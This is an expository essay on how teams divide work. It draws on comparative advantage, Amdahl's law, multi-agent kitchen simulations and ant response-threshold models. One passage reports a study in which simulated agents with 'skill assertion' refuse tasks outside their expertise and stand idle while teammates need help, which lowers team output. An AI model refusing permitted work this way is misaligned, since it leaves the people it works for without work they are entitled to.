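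The argument assumes that each cook's output is proportional to the time spent and that a chop is equally useful whoever does it. It also leaves out any output lost by working together. In the example, specialists make 3.6 dishes an hour and separate cooks make 3.15, so if handovers and waiting cut the specialists' output by more than an eighth, the cooks would produce more by making whole dishes separately.

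So far B has been slower at plating but able to do it, which is a soft difference in skill. A difference is hard when one member cannot do a subtask at all, as in the last row of the table. If each cook works alone, they then make only A's 2.4 dishes an hour, because B cannot finish any. If B chops, the team makes 3.6, the same as when B could plate slowly, because the best plan never used B's plating. If A also lost the ability to chop, neither cook could make a dish alone, but the team could make 3 an hour with B chopping and A plating. The cooks would then have to specialise because each could do only one subtask, whatever their relative speeds.

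A hard limit on one member's skills does not determine what the others do. In the last row of the table, B can only chop, but A still does both jobs in the best plan. How much the team loses in handovers matters less than with a soft difference, because going back to separate work would reduce the team's output by a third.

### More subtasks

Most jobs have more than two subtasks. Rosen (1977), in *Labor Quality, the Demand for Skills, and Market Selection*, studied how to assign workers of several types to any number of tasks that a product needs in fixed proportions. If the product needs $a_i$ units of task $i$, and the workforce supplies $T_i$ units in total, then output is

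$$x=\min\left(\frac{T_1}{a_1},\frac{T_2}{a_2},\ldots,\frac{T_n}{a_n}\right).$$

As in the kitchen, the task with the fewest units completed determines the team's output. A worker of type $j$ who works full time on task $i$ produces $t_{ij}$ units, and one who works half the time produces half as much. Type $j$ has a comparative advantage over type $k$ in task $h$ relative to task $i$ if $t_{hj}/t_{ij}>t_{hk}/t_{ik}$, the same comparison of ratios as for the two cooks.

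Rosen found that assigning workers against their comparative advantage is the least productive arrangement, worse than having each type work independently. The best arrangement usually still leaves some workers doing more than one task. In the example, A spends 10% of the time chopping because B cannot chop enough for both. The task each cook should favour depends on their skills, but who has to help the other depends on the recipe. If each dish needed two platings, A would plate all the time and B would spend about 17 minutes of each hour helping with the plating. Both would specialise completely only if the recipe matched their speeds, for instance with four platings for every three chops.

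Rosen showed that when two types of worker divide many tasks, they need to share at most one, provided that the ratio of their skills is different for each task. Suppose each dish also needs one wash, and A can do 5 washes an hour and B can do 2. A is four times as fast as B at plating, two and a half times as fast at washing and twice as fast at chopping. In the best plan, A does all the plating, B does all the chopping, and they share the washing, where A's relative advantage is in the middle. Together they make 2.4 dishes an hour, compared with about 2.17 if they work separately.

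The method can also assign each task a value, measured in dishes. In the original two-task kitchen, a chop is worth 0.4 of a dish and a plating 0.6. An hour of A's time is then worth 2.4 dishes whichever job A does, while an hour of B's time is worth 1.2 dishes if B chops and only 0.6 if B plates. With B chopping, the two hours add up to 3.6 dishes, the most the team can make. An extra hour from B is worth half an extra hour from A because B chops half as fast as A, and chopping is the task they share. B's much slower plating doesn't affect this ratio.

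Rosen also concluded that if managers group tasks into jobs according to who is relatively good at what, then what counts as an occupation depends on the mix of skills in the workforce as well as on the technology. Two kitchens with the same equipment and menu could sensibly divide the work differently because they employ different cooks.

### When people choose their own jobs

Rosen's assignment describes what a planner would choose. In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy asked what happens when people choose for themselves, in a village where everyone either hunts or fishes. Each villager chooses the work that would earn them more. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage*, lists the three factors that determine Roy's answer: how skills are distributed, how technology turns skill into wages, and how the skills correlate across the population.

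The correlation between skills matters because good hunters may also be good at fishing. Suppose rabbits and fish sell for the same price. In a week, one villager can catch 10 rabbits or 5 fish, another 11 rabbits or 10 fish, and a third 12 rabbits or 20 fish. The first two hunt and the third fishes, although the third is the best hunter in the village. Hunting skill varies little and fishing skill varies a lot, so the person who is good at both earns more by fishing. Cook A is likewise the faster chopper but mostly plates.

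Prices also affect the division of labour. If the price of fish rises by half, the second villager can earn the equivalent of 15 rabbits by fishing and will give up hunting, even though nobody's skills have changed. An observer therefore cannot tell who is best at each task just from knowing who does it. Knowing the villagers' catches is not enough either, because a hunter's catch does not show how many fish the same person would have caught.

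Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that if skills are log-normally distributed, earnings are less unequal when workers follow their comparative advantage than when they are assigned to sectors at random. In a team with one shared reward, the planner's prices determine who does which task, as market prices do in the village.

### Practice as a rival explanation

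The cooks in the example have fixed speeds, and Rosen deliberately left out the gains that come from practice. Other economists consider those gains more important than any difference people start with. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, assume that all workers are intrinsically identical and contrast this with Roy's assumption of built-in comparative advantages.

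In their model, making a product requires many equally difficult tasks, and workers divide their time between learning a task and doing it. A team of $n$ people shares the tasks equally. With more people, each person has fewer tasks and can spend more time both learning and doing each one. Output per person, before the costs of working together, grows in proportion to $n^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ measures how much learning time improves a worker's productivity. If $\theta=0.5$, two people who split the tasks each produce about 1.41 times as much as they would alone. If $\theta=0$, learning does not help, and they gain nothing by splitting the tasks, like the two identical cooks in the table.

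Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits the size of teams. They give the example of paediatricians, most of whom do not specialise in one childhood disease. Parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists to find out. The best team size is the one at which the extra output from another member just covers the extra cost of coordination.

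Becker and Murphy accept that intrinsic differences are "not negligible" but have "no doubt" that the differences produced by specialising matter far more. Their model cannot test this, because it contains no intrinsic differences. It does show that a difference in skill between two specialists may result from their specialising rather than cause it.

If the cooks are identical and improve with practice, the team benefits when one specialises in chopping, but it does not matter which one. If their skill ratios differ and practice brings no gains, swapping their jobs lowers output. Many real teams probably have both unequal skills and gains from practice. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, used similar reasoning to explain why married women in almost all societies specialised in raising children while men did most of the paid work. Training in a skill is more worthwhile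 when its owner uses it for more hours, so a couple gains a lot by dividing the work sharply. Because that gain is large, a small biological difference or a little discrimination is enough to determine which partner does which job. Becker concluded that the evidence cannot easily distinguish between biological and cultural explanations.

Given Becker's argument, "unequal skill caused the specialisation" can mean that unequal skill is why the team divided the work at all, or why a particular member has a particular job. A slight difference in skill could fully explain which member does the chopping but almost none of the benefit of having a specialist chopper.

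Pollak (2013), in *Allocating Household Time*, re-examined Becker's theory of the family and traced specialisation to the assumption that partners' hours are perfect substitutes in household work, meaning that one partner's time can replace the other's at a fixed rate. Under this assumption, efficiency implies specialisation even if nobody can improve their skills, as long as the partners have no preferences about the work itself. The cooks' chopping is interchangeable in the same way, but when their skill ratios are equal, a specialised plan is only one of many equally good plans. The assumption fails for jobs that need two people at once, such as carrying a heavy table, because neither partner can do the other's share.

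### Whether people find the gains

Skill ratios determine the best division of work, but a team may not find it. Like the agents trained in large kitchens, the two cooks can get stuck in a worse routine, because neither can increase output by changing alone when the numbers of chops and platings match. This is true whether the team makes 3.0, 3.15 or 3.6 dishes an hour. To get from 3.15 to 3.6, B has to plate less while A plates more.

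Crockett, Smith and Wilson (2006), in *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process*, studied a similar problem with students at George Mason University. Each student had a house and a field in a virtual village and produced red and blue goods. Students earned money only for complete sets of goods in their own house. A set was three reds and one blue for half the students, and one red and two blues for the others.

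The students also differed in ability. In each production phase, those who needed mostly reds could make up to 130 reds or about 22 blues. The others could make up to 110 blues or about 25 reds. A red-skilled student working alone could earn at most 30 cents a period, and a blue-skilled student 26 cents. If both specialised fully and traded, they could earn 90 and 80 cents respectively. A student who specialised and failed to trade earned nothing.

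The researchers did not tell the students that they could move goods into someone else's house. The students did not know there were two types of student, and in the main version they had to discover their own abilities by trying. Each session had 40 periods. In most of them, the students had 10 seconds to produce goods and 90 seconds to move them and talk in a chat room. The researchers ran six sessions for each group size (two, four and eight students), always with equal numbers of the two types. They counted students as specialists if those students spent at least 90% of their production time on the good in which they had a comparative advantage.

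In 16 of the 18 groups, the students discovered that they could exchange goods. In the groups of two and four, only 1% to 3% of students specialised during the first six periods, but after the last rest break 50% did in the pairs and 77% in the groups of four. In the groups of eight, the share rose only from 16% to 22%. Three of the six pairs earned close to the maximum, while the other three stayed near what they could have earned alone.

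One successful pair took until the eighteenth period to realise that they could give each other goods, which gave them a reason to compare skills. One student wrote "i make blues faster" and asked which colour the other made faster. After learning each other's strengths in a few lines of conversation, they agreed to make one colour each and specialised completely in the next period.

To test whether people were held back by not knowing their own abilities, the researchers gave some groups of four a table of what they could produce and other groups a table that filled in as they tried different amounts. Neither table raised the share of specialists at the end, which was 69% with the full table, 55% with the table that filled in, and 77% with no table. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the full table may have helped students coordinate but also shown them how much they could lose by giving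 up the safe option.

Finding the right partner seems to have been harder. In a group of eight, only four of the other seven students had the opposite skills, and many students tried trading with nearly everyone before going back to working alone. The researchers therefore ran six more sessions in which eight students began as four pairs. After 20 periods the pairs joined into groups of four, and after 30 they formed one group of eight. By the end, two thirds of the students had specialised and earned at least double what they could alone, and each of them traded only with their original partner. These groups were significantly more efficient in the final periods than those that had started with eight.

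The students kept their own earnings, so they had to trust a partner before giving up the safe option. A team with one shared reward does not have that problem, so the low rates of specialisation in the large groups may be a poor guide to how such a team would do. The experiment was also easier than Ricardo's case because each type was better outright at one good, so nobody had to recognise that someone slower at everything still had something to offer.

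The researchers also built increasing returns into the experiment, which gave students a reason to specialise besides unequal ability. Doubling the time spent on reds raised a red-skilled student's output more than fivefold, and doubling the time spent on blues raised a blue-skilled student's output fourfold. Two red-skilled students with identical abilities could therefore gain a little by specialising in different goods. In one group of four, two red-skilled students did almost exactly this and averaged 34.8 and 46.2 cents a period towards the end, compared with 30 cents for the best solo plan. A red-skilled student with a blue-skilled partner could make 90 cents, so most of the available gain depended on pairing people with different abilities. Stable pairs of red-skilled students formed in 5 of the 19 groups of four, and groups with such pairs tended to earn less overall.

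## When unequal skills and bottlenecks act together

Most teams have both unequal members and shared equipment. Task parallelizability accounts only for the equipment and comparative advantage only for the skills, so a manager can't use either one alone to divide the work between a fast cook and a slow cook who share one knife. Computer engineers have worked on this combination for decades, because many computers contain processors of different speeds and most programs include steps that only one processor can run at a time.

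### Amdahl's law for unequal processors

Amdahl's law in its usual form assumes identical processors. Moncrieff, Overill and Wilson (1994), in *α critical for Parallel Processors*, asked how much of a program has to run in parallel for many slow processors to beat a few fast ones. The Cray C-90 had 16 processors, each with a peak speed of 952 million calculations a second, and the Cray T3D had 2,048, each with a peak of 150 million. The T3D could do about twenty times as many calculations in total, yet it was faster only if more than 98.9% of the program could run in parallel. On steps that can't run in parallel, one T3D processor works at less than a sixth of the speed of a C-90 processor while the other 2,047 wait.

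The obvious remedy is to use both kinds of machine. Moncrieff et al. (1996), in *Heterogeneous Computing Machines and Amdahl's Law*, showed that for some mixtures of serial and parallel work, a system of different machines performs significantly better than any of the machines in it. In the Cray example, each machine alone does about 13,100 million calculations a second at the break-even point. If one C-90 processor ran the serial 1.1% of the program and the T3D ran the rest, and moving data between them took no time, the pair would reach about 67,700 million. Extra hardware alone does not explain this gain, since two C-90s would reach only about 22,700 million and two T3Ds about 13,300 million.

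Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, studied the same choice inside a single chip, where the designer has a fixed budget to spend on cores, the separate processors that the chip contains. Suppose the budget is $n$ units. A small core costs one unit and works at speed 1. A big core costs $r$ units and works at speed $\sqrt{r}$, so doubling a core's speed takes four units. The chip has one big core, and small cores use up the rest of the budget. If a fraction $f$ of the work can run in parallel, the big core does the serial part alone and then all the cores share the parallel part. The speed-up over one small core is

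$$S=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{\sqrt{r}}+\dfrac{f}{\sqrt{r}+n-r}}.$$

Suppose a job takes one small core 1,000 minutes, 25 of them serial, and a chip has a budget of 256 units. With 256 small cores, the serial part still takes 25 minutes, during which 255 cores are idle, and the parallel part takes 3.8, for a total of 28.8 minutes. With one big core of 64 units and 192 small ones, the serial part takes 3.1 minutes and the parallel part 4.9, for a total of 8 minutes. That is a speed-up of 125 over one small core, compared with 51.2 for the best chip with identical cores of any size.

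The big core uses 64 units but is only eight times as fast as a small core, and it slows the parallel part by about a minute. It still shortens the whole job, because it saves nearly 22 minutes at a stage when the small cores would have nothing to do. The advantage grows with the size of the chip. At 16 units, with 99% of the work parallel, the mixed and uniform designs both reach a speed-up of about 14. At 1,024 units, with 97.5% parallel, the mixed design reaches 364.5 and the uniform design 102.5.

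This division of labour requires both a serial part and a difference in speed. If the work had no serial part, the big core would do a larger share of the same work as the other cores. Any core could do the serial part equally well if they all ran at the same speed.

Hill and Marty also assume that the cores finish the parallel part at the same moment, which is hard to arrange when their speeds differ. Al-hayanni, Xia and colleagues give an example in *Amdahl's Law in the Context of Heterogeneous Many-core Systems* of three cores with speeds 4, 3 and 6. If 39 units of work are split into equal shares of 13, the slowest core needs 4.3 time units and the other two wait for it. If the shares are 12, 9 and 18, all three finish after 3 time units. Software written for identical cores usually hands out equal shares. The balancing programs on commercial chips never achieved the ideal split, and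 sometimes did worse than equal shares.

Similarly, Mieczkowski and colleagues note that one slow agent can delay a whole team of language models if a coordinator has fixed the assignments in advance. Agents that pick up tasks as they go can work around a slow teammate, but they exchange more messages and are more likely to overwrite each other's work.

### Two cooks, one knife and one plating station

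The cores in these models differ only in speed, so a faster core is faster by the same factor on every task. Cooks A and B from the earlier example also differ in what they are relatively good at. In an hour, A can do 6 chops or 4 platings, and B can do 3 chops or 1 plating. With plenty of equipment, they can make at most 3.6 dishes an hour. In the next case, they have only one knife and one plating station, and only one cook can use each at a time.

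The plan that made 3.6 dishes no longer works, because it has both cooks chopping for six minutes of every hour. When A takes the knife, B has to stop chopping, and the only other job is plating. This leaves two arrangements that keep both cooks busy. With B chopping and A plating, they do 3 chops and 4 platings an hour. With A chopping and B plating, they do 6 chops and 1 plating. If they use the second arrangement for a fraction $x$ of the time, the numbers of chops and platings match when

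$$3+3x=4-3x,$$

which gives $x=\tfrac16$ and 3.5 dishes an hour.

The cooks therefore have to swap jobs for ten minutes of every hour, during which B does the job B is worst at. Their JSD falls from 0.69 to 0.42, so in this kitchen the bottleneck makes the best plan less specialised.

The table shows the output of this plan and two simpler ones in dishes an hour, both for A and B and for two cooks who each work at A's speeds. In the third column, each cook plates only what they have chopped. In the last column, the roles never change and B chops.

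| Cooks and equipment | Best plan | Each makes whole dishes | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooks like A, plenty of equipment | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Two cooks like A, one knife and one station | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A and B, plenty of equipment | 3.6 | 3.15 | 3.0 |
| A and B, one knife and one station | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Two cooks like A can make 4 dishes an hour with the single knife and station, either by keeping fixed roles or by each making whole dishes and starting fifteen minutes apart. As with the shared chopping board, specialising helps equally skilled cooks with the bottleneck only if switching jobs or missing a turn wastes time.

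When A and B have unequal skills and plenty of equipment, they do better making whole dishes than keeping fixed roles, by 3.15 to 3.0. With only one knife and one station, fixed roles do better, by 3.0 to 2.8, even though switching is free. The figure of 2.8 is generous because it assumes that B leaves the plating station whenever A needs it. Unequal skills and limited equipment together thus give fixed roles an advantage that neither gives alone.

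The best plan still produces half a dish more than fixed roles. But if swapping places reduces the team's output by more than a seventh, through walking, washing hands or losing track of orders, A and B would make more with fixed roles, which yield 3.0 dishes. A bottleneck can therefore lead a team to specialise completely in practice, even though it makes the ideal plan less specialised.

Skills also determine which piece of equipment is the bottleneck. A second knife brings A and B back to 3.6 dishes an hour, while a second plating station adds nothing. In the same kitchen, two cooks like A get back to 4.8 with a second station and gain nothing from a second knife. A and B run short of chopped food because B chops slowly and never needs to plate if there are enough knives, whereas two cooks like A run short of plating time.

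Finally, suppose B works at half A's speed, at 3 chops or 2 platings an hour. With plenty of equipment, this difference gave them no reason to specialise. With one knife and one station, they can still make 3.6 dishes an hour, but only if A plates and B chops for four fifths of the time and they swap for the rest. Each dish needs more time at the plating station than at the knife, so the faster cook should mostly plate, just as the big core should run the serial part. So when equipment is short, a cook can have a particular role just by being faster at everything.

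### Agents that will not or cannot switch

The plan that makes 3.5 dishes depends on both cooks being willing to do their second-best job. Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Specialists*, simulated kitchens where cooks are not always willing to do this. Their agents follow simple written rules and have no experience of working together. Some orders are for steak, which must be fetched, grilled, plated and served in that order. Others are for onion soup, for which several agents can fetch and chop onions at once.

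The researchers randomly assign each agent four traits: how readily it agrees to help, how often it starts a collaboration, whether it prefers new orders or ones already under way, and skill assertion, which makes it refuse tasks outside its expertise. When every agent had skill assertion, the team completed significantly fewer meals. Agents that would only grill stood idle while others needed help, and skill assertion was the main source of uneven workloads. The loss was smaller when the specialists also sought out collaborators and had preferences about which orders to take, because they then found suitable work earlier.

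The refusals also changed who worked with whom. With skill assertion at 100%, agents mostly collaborated with others of the same speciality, and the collaboration network broke into separate clusters. Its assortativity was 0.578, where 0 would mean that speciality made no difference to the choice of partner and 1 that agents worked only within their own speciality. With no skill assertion, the agents formed one dense network.

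A refusal acts as a bottleneck because a kitchen with four grills but only one agent willing to grill effectively has one grill. If A refuses to chop and B refuses to plate, they make 3.0 dishes an hour and A is idle for a quarter of the time. If A refuses to plate and B refuses to chop, they make one dish an hour. Panny and colleagues varied the agents' willingness but not their skill, so their results show the effect of rigid roles, not that unequal skill creates those roles. They suggest that designers could encourage agents to accept an occasional task outside their main expertise.

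*MEAL* tested agents with enforced limits on what each could do. Pairs of agents learned to cook in 20 simulated kitchens, one after another. In one version the agents were identical. In the other, a chef could load onions but not pick up plates, and a waiter could pick up plates but not onions. The average delivery score was 0.90 with identical agents and 0.68 with a chef and a waiter. Neither agent could help when the other fell behind, and filling a pot with three onions often took more steps than collecting a plate and delivering the soup, so the waiter had to wait for the chef. Some of the loss arose because roles were redrawn for each kitchen, so an agent that had learned to be a chef might have to start again as a waiter.

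A floor plan can make agents with equal skills depend on each other in the same way. In another version, counters divided the kitchen so that neither agent could complete a soup without handing things across. The division made little difference in the easiest kitchens, where the score was 1.61 without it and 1.59 with it. In the hardest, the score fell from 1.13 to 0.82, and in some kitchens the agents never found a way to hand anything over. These scores are not comparable with those of the chef and the waiter because the researchers used a different learning method here.

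### Language models with equal and complementary skills

Experiments that give a team unequal skills and then take the inequality away are rarer. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one in a simulated village called CAREB-MAS, described in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*. The simulation has eighteen agents, each run by a language model, and lasts 30 rounds. Two families have six members each, and the other six agents have no relatives. In each round the agents form communities, discuss what to do, and then decide individually how to divide their labour among three goods. Each community pools what its members make and shares it out according to their tastes.

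Ji and colleagues ran two conditions five times each. In one, all the agents start with a skill of 2 in every good. In the other, the first family starts with skills of 4, 1 and 1 in the three goods, the second with 1, 4 and 1, and the agents without relatives with 1, 1 and 4. An agent's output of a good is its labour multiplied by the logarithm of one plus its skill, so an agent with a skill of 4 initially makes about 46% more in a day than one with a skill of 2. The village has no bottlenecks, because any number of agents can make the same good at once.

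Lock-in, their measure of stable specialisation, rose faster with complementary skills and levelled off at 0.985, compared with 0.972 with equal skills. They conclude that differences in skill themselves speed up specialisation.

The score cannot support that conclusion. It measures how closely an agent's division of labour matches the proportions of its skills, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An agent with equal skills who splits every day evenly between the three goods scores exactly 1, although it is a complete generalist. An agent with skills of 4, 1 and 1 who works only on its best good is a complete specialist, and it starts at 0.94. (A formula in an appendix to the paper compares skills with tastes instead, which has even less to do with what the agents do.)

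Practice raises the score further. Each round, an agent's skill in a good rises by the share of its labour it spent on that good, so its skills gradually approach the same proportions as its labour. An agent that starts with equal skills and works on a single good for all 30 rounds ends with skills of 32, 2 and 2 and a score above 0.99. Agents that keep to almost any steady division of labour end with a score close to 1, whatever skills they started with.

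Changes unrelated to skill also moved the score by amounts similar to or larger than the gap of 0.013. When Ji and colleagues removed the parts of their program that handle emotion, moral judgement and social identity, the score in the equal-skills village rose from 0.971 to 0.979. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran the agents instead of DeepSeek-V3, the score was 0.833. At most, the gap shows that agents with complementary skills matched their work to their skills slightly more closely. Ji and colleagues also define a measure of how unevenly each agent divides its labour in the last fifth of the simulation, which would test specialisation directly, but they report no values for it.

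The agents' welfare is more informative. It was higher with complementary skills in all three groups, by about 9% on average. Agents that use complementary skills should see such a gain, but the comparison does not show how much each agent specialised.

### Tests that separate the causes

Suppose two agents who differ in skill and share scarce equipment divide a job between them. The skill difference, the scarcity or both could have caused the split. Three changes to the setup would help show which, provided that the agents have time to adjust after each one.

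| Change | Skills cause the split | Bottleneck causes the split | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both agents the same skills | It fades | It stays | It may stay, but either agent can take either job |
| Swap the agents' skills | The agents trade jobs | They have no reason to trade | They trade jobs, and the split is about as strong |
| Remove the bottleneck | It stays | It fades | It can get weaker or stronger |

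Equalising the skills can move the bottleneck. If B acquires A's speeds in the kitchen with one knife and one plating station, the shortage shifts from the knife to the plating station, so the experimenter has changed both the skills and the bottleneck. Recording where agents queue before and after the change helps to detect this.

The second test needs a record of which agent does which job, because the JSD stays the same if two cooks swap jobs completely. With the same record, an experimenter can run an easier version of the test by training the same pair many times from different random starting points. If skills matter, the same agent should end up with the same job most of the time. If the agents are equally able and only the bottleneck divides them, each should get each job about half the time.

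If the split gets stronger in the third test, that is a sign that the agents differ in skill. Adding a second knife raises the JSD of A and B's best plan from 0.42 to 0.69, because they no longer have to swap.

Role instructions, kitchen size and reward rules like those in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* can also affect how the team splits the work, so they have to stay fixed throughout.

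Only the third test has been tried thoroughly. Mieczkowski and colleagues varied the pots and passages but used only equally skilled agents, so their results don't show how a bottleneck affects a pair with unequal skills.

Two studies come close to the first test. Ji and colleagues compared equal with unequal skills, but their task had no bottleneck and their score cannot detect specialisation. *MEAL* compared identical agents with a chef and a waiter, but it counted soups instead of measuring specialisation, and its limits on ability left the agents no choice about how to split the work. *MEAL* also reassigned roles at random, which resembles the second test, but an agent that can no longer pick up plates has to change jobs. A proper swap needs soft differences in skill, so that agents could keep their old jobs and do them badly.

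None of these experiments varies skills and equipment together. One that did could use the four kitchens in the table of cooks, with learning agents in place of A and B and a second pair who both work at A's speeds. The best output for each kitchen is already known from the arithmetic, so the experiment would also show whether the agents find the best split of work or only a stable one.

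## How small differences grow into fixed roles

In Becker and Murphy's model, identical workers become unequal by practising different tasks. Unequal skill can therefore be a result of divided work as well as a cause of it, and people have argued since antiquity about which matters more.

### Plato and Adam Smith on natural talent

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and his friend Adeimantus plan an imaginary city. They ask whether a farmer should grow food for everybody, or spend a quarter of his time on his own food and the rest on his own house, clothes and shoes. Socrates prefers the first because people's natures differ: "One man is naturally fitted for one task, and another for another." He adds that a person does better at one trade than at several, and that some work spoils if the worker is busy elsewhere at the critical moment. Later he says that nobody becomes an expert even at draughts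 or dice without practising from childhood. So the city would have some reason to divide its work even if all its citizens had the same nature.

Adam Smith gave natural differences a much smaller role. In "Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that differences in talent between people of different professions are often less the cause of the division of labour than its effect. His example is a philosopher and a street porter. He supposed that neither their parents nor their playmates could see much difference between them until they were six or eight, and that the gap widened gradually after they took up different occupations.

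Smith offered no measurements, and his account of how trades began starts with a difference in skill. In a tribe of hunters, one person makes bows and arrows "with more readiness and dexterity than any other", trades them for meat, and ends up doing little else. This fits his view that skill comes mostly from practice, if the bow-maker's early lead was small and practice added the rest. Plato and Smith both thought skill depends on nature and practice, but they disagreed about how much each matters.

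Smith also thought that differences are useless without a way to pool the results. A mastiff and a greyhound differ more by nature than a philosopher and a porter, he wrote, but the mastiff's strength doesn't help the greyhound because dogs don't trade. A team with one shared reward doesn't need trade to pool its results.

### Response thresholds

Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, use the example of washing up to explain how ants might divide their work when no ant gives orders. Some people wash up as soon as there are two plates in the sink, and others can ignore a full sink. In a shared house, the person quickest to notice dirty dishes washes up most of the time, although nobody agreed to it.

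A response threshold is the strength of demand for a task at which an individual tends to start doing it. The demand might be the number of dirty plates, the hunger of the larvae or the temperature of the nest. If the demand is $s$ and the individual's threshold is $\theta$, the chance of starting is

$$P=\frac{s^n}{s^n+\theta^n},$$

in the general form that *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* gives. The chance is one half when demand equals the threshold. The exponent $n$ sets how sharply behaviour changes around that point.

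Suppose a tidy housemate has a threshold of four plates and a relaxed one a threshold of eight. With $n=2$, their chances of starting are as follows.

| Plates in the sink | Tidy housemate starts | Relaxed housemate starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 69% | 36% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% |

Two more plates arrive between one look at the sink and the next, the housemates look in random order, and whoever starts washes everything. At the first look there are two plates, and three times out of four neither housemate washes them. At the second look there are four, and the tidy housemate starts half the time. Once the sink is empty, the next round begins with two plates, when the relaxed housemate hardly ever starts. The pile reaches eight plates in only 6% of rounds. Over many rounds the tidy housemate does 74% of the washing-up. If $n$ is 10, which makes each person's behaviour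 closer to a switch, the tidy housemate does 98%.

The relaxed housemate does little because the other one keeps the pile small, but would wash every plate if living alone. The threshold model therefore explains how a colony can have both specialists and reserves. In 1984 the biologist E. O. Wilson changed the proportions of large and small workers in colonies of big-headed ants. When small workers were scarce, the large ones filled in for them, according to a summary from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) showed that a model with fixed thresholds accounts for Wilson's observations.

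Thresholds determine which workers do a task much more than how many do it. In the model that Duarte and colleagues use, demand for a task grows by $\delta$ at each step and each active worker reduces it by $\alpha$, so demand is steady when $\delta/\alpha$ workers are active. With their values of $\delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, that is about 33 workers per task in a colony of 100, whatever the thresholds are, provided the colony can reach a steady state.

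*Ants in a Labyrinth* lists evidence for response thresholds in ants, bees, wasps and termites. But Duarte and colleagues point out that the two groups of workers in the original model had different thresholds from the start, so it is no surprise that they behaved differently.

### How practice separates identical workers

Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let the thresholds change. When a worker does a task, its threshold for that task falls, and when it does anything else, the threshold rises. If the worker spends a fraction $x$ of its time on the task, the change per unit of time is

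$$\Delta\theta=-x\,\xi+(1-x)\,\varphi,$$

where $\xi$ is the learning rate and $\varphi$ the forgetting rate. In their main example these are 10 and 1. The threshold then falls if the worker spends more than one eleventh of its time on the task, and otherwise rises, within limits of 1 and 1,000.

Two workers might both start with a threshold of 500. By chance, one does the task for twenty units of time while the other does something else. The first worker's threshold falls to 300 and the second's rises to 520. At a demand of 300, the first now starts the task half the time and the second only a quarter of the time, so the first is likely to do it next too, and the gap widens.

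Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five identical workers and two tasks, with small random differences in the local conditions each worker met. Three workers came to specialise in one task and two in the other. The three spent about 55% of their time on their main task and the two about 80%, and all five spent about 5% on the other task. Both tasks got the same amount of work, about 1.75 workers' worth, because the smaller group worked more. When the researchers gave the workers random thresholds at the start, those with low thresholds for a task were more likely to specialise in it, and one worker specialised in both.

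Whether workers diverge depends on the balance between learning and forgetting. In colonies of 100 workers whose learning and forgetting rates added up to 11, workers divided the tasks when the forgetting rate was between 0.4 and 2. Below that range every worker specialised in both tasks, and above it nobody specialised.

If an experimenter removes all the specialists in one task, other workers will take over. With fixed thresholds, the original specialists should get their job back whenever they return. The model, in which thresholds change, predicts that the outcome depends on how long they were away. In the simulation, the substitutes started to take over after an absence of about 1,700 time units, and they tended to keep the job if the absence exceeded 3,700.

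Tanaka, Hojo and Shimoji (2022), in *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*, studied a queenless Japanese ant. They separated the nurses, who care for the young, from the foragers, who work outside, and kept them apart for a week before reuniting them. During the separation, 105 of 391 ants in the forager groups turned to nursing, while only 37 of 490 in the nurse groups turned to foraging.

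About half of the foragers that had become nurses were still nursing, and only about 1% were foraging, which fits the reinforcement model. But 78% of the nurses that had become foragers went back to nursing and 3% foraged, so their week of foraging had no visible effect. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that reproduction explains the difference. Nurses are generally young and can still lay eggs, so they have something to gain by staying in the nest, while older foragers have mostly lost that ability.

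### Sharing food and competing for rewards

Sharing food can be enough to put identical animals in different jobs, even if their thresholds are equal and never change. Suppose two animals each burn one unit of food an hour, and each forages when its reserves fall below 50. A trip takes five hours and brings back ten units. One animal has 49 units and the other, which ate more recently, has 55.

Two animals start with 49 and 55 units of energy, and the one with less goes out to forage. Each uses five units during the trip, and the forager finds ten units of food. If the forager keeps all the food, it ends with 54 units and its partner with 50. The forager then stays at home and its partner soon has to go out, so the two take turns. If the forager gives half the food away, both return to their starting levels, so the same animal goes out again, and this repeats indefinitely. If foraging burns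 more energy than staying at home, the forager is hungrier after each trip and the split becomes firmer.

The two animals have the same abilities and the same threshold. They differ only by a recent meal, and sharing prevents that difference from disappearing. An experimenter could distinguish this from a lasting difference in threshold by moving the animals to new groups and giving them all equal reserves. A lasting difference in threshold would still push each animal towards its old job, while a difference in hunger would be gone.

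Competition can also lead identical learners to specialise. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, had eight identical learners make predictions in six areas, including the weather and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions change between a few types, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. At each step, every learner picks one of five forecasting methods, and only the learner with the best result updates its beliefs. The winner becomes more confident in its method for those conditions, and its recorded preference for them increases. A learner that wins early on rainy days therefore gets more practice on them.

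Li scores each learner from 0, if it prefers all conditions equally, to 1, if it prefers only one. Learners that chose methods at random averaged 0.13, and learners with competition alone averaged 0.33. The average rose to 0.75 when learners also got a bonus in their preferred conditions. With four types of conditions, a score of 0.13 corresponds to a learner with about 53% of its preference on one type and the rest spread evenly. A score of 0.33 corresponds to about 70% on one type, and 0.75 to about 92%.

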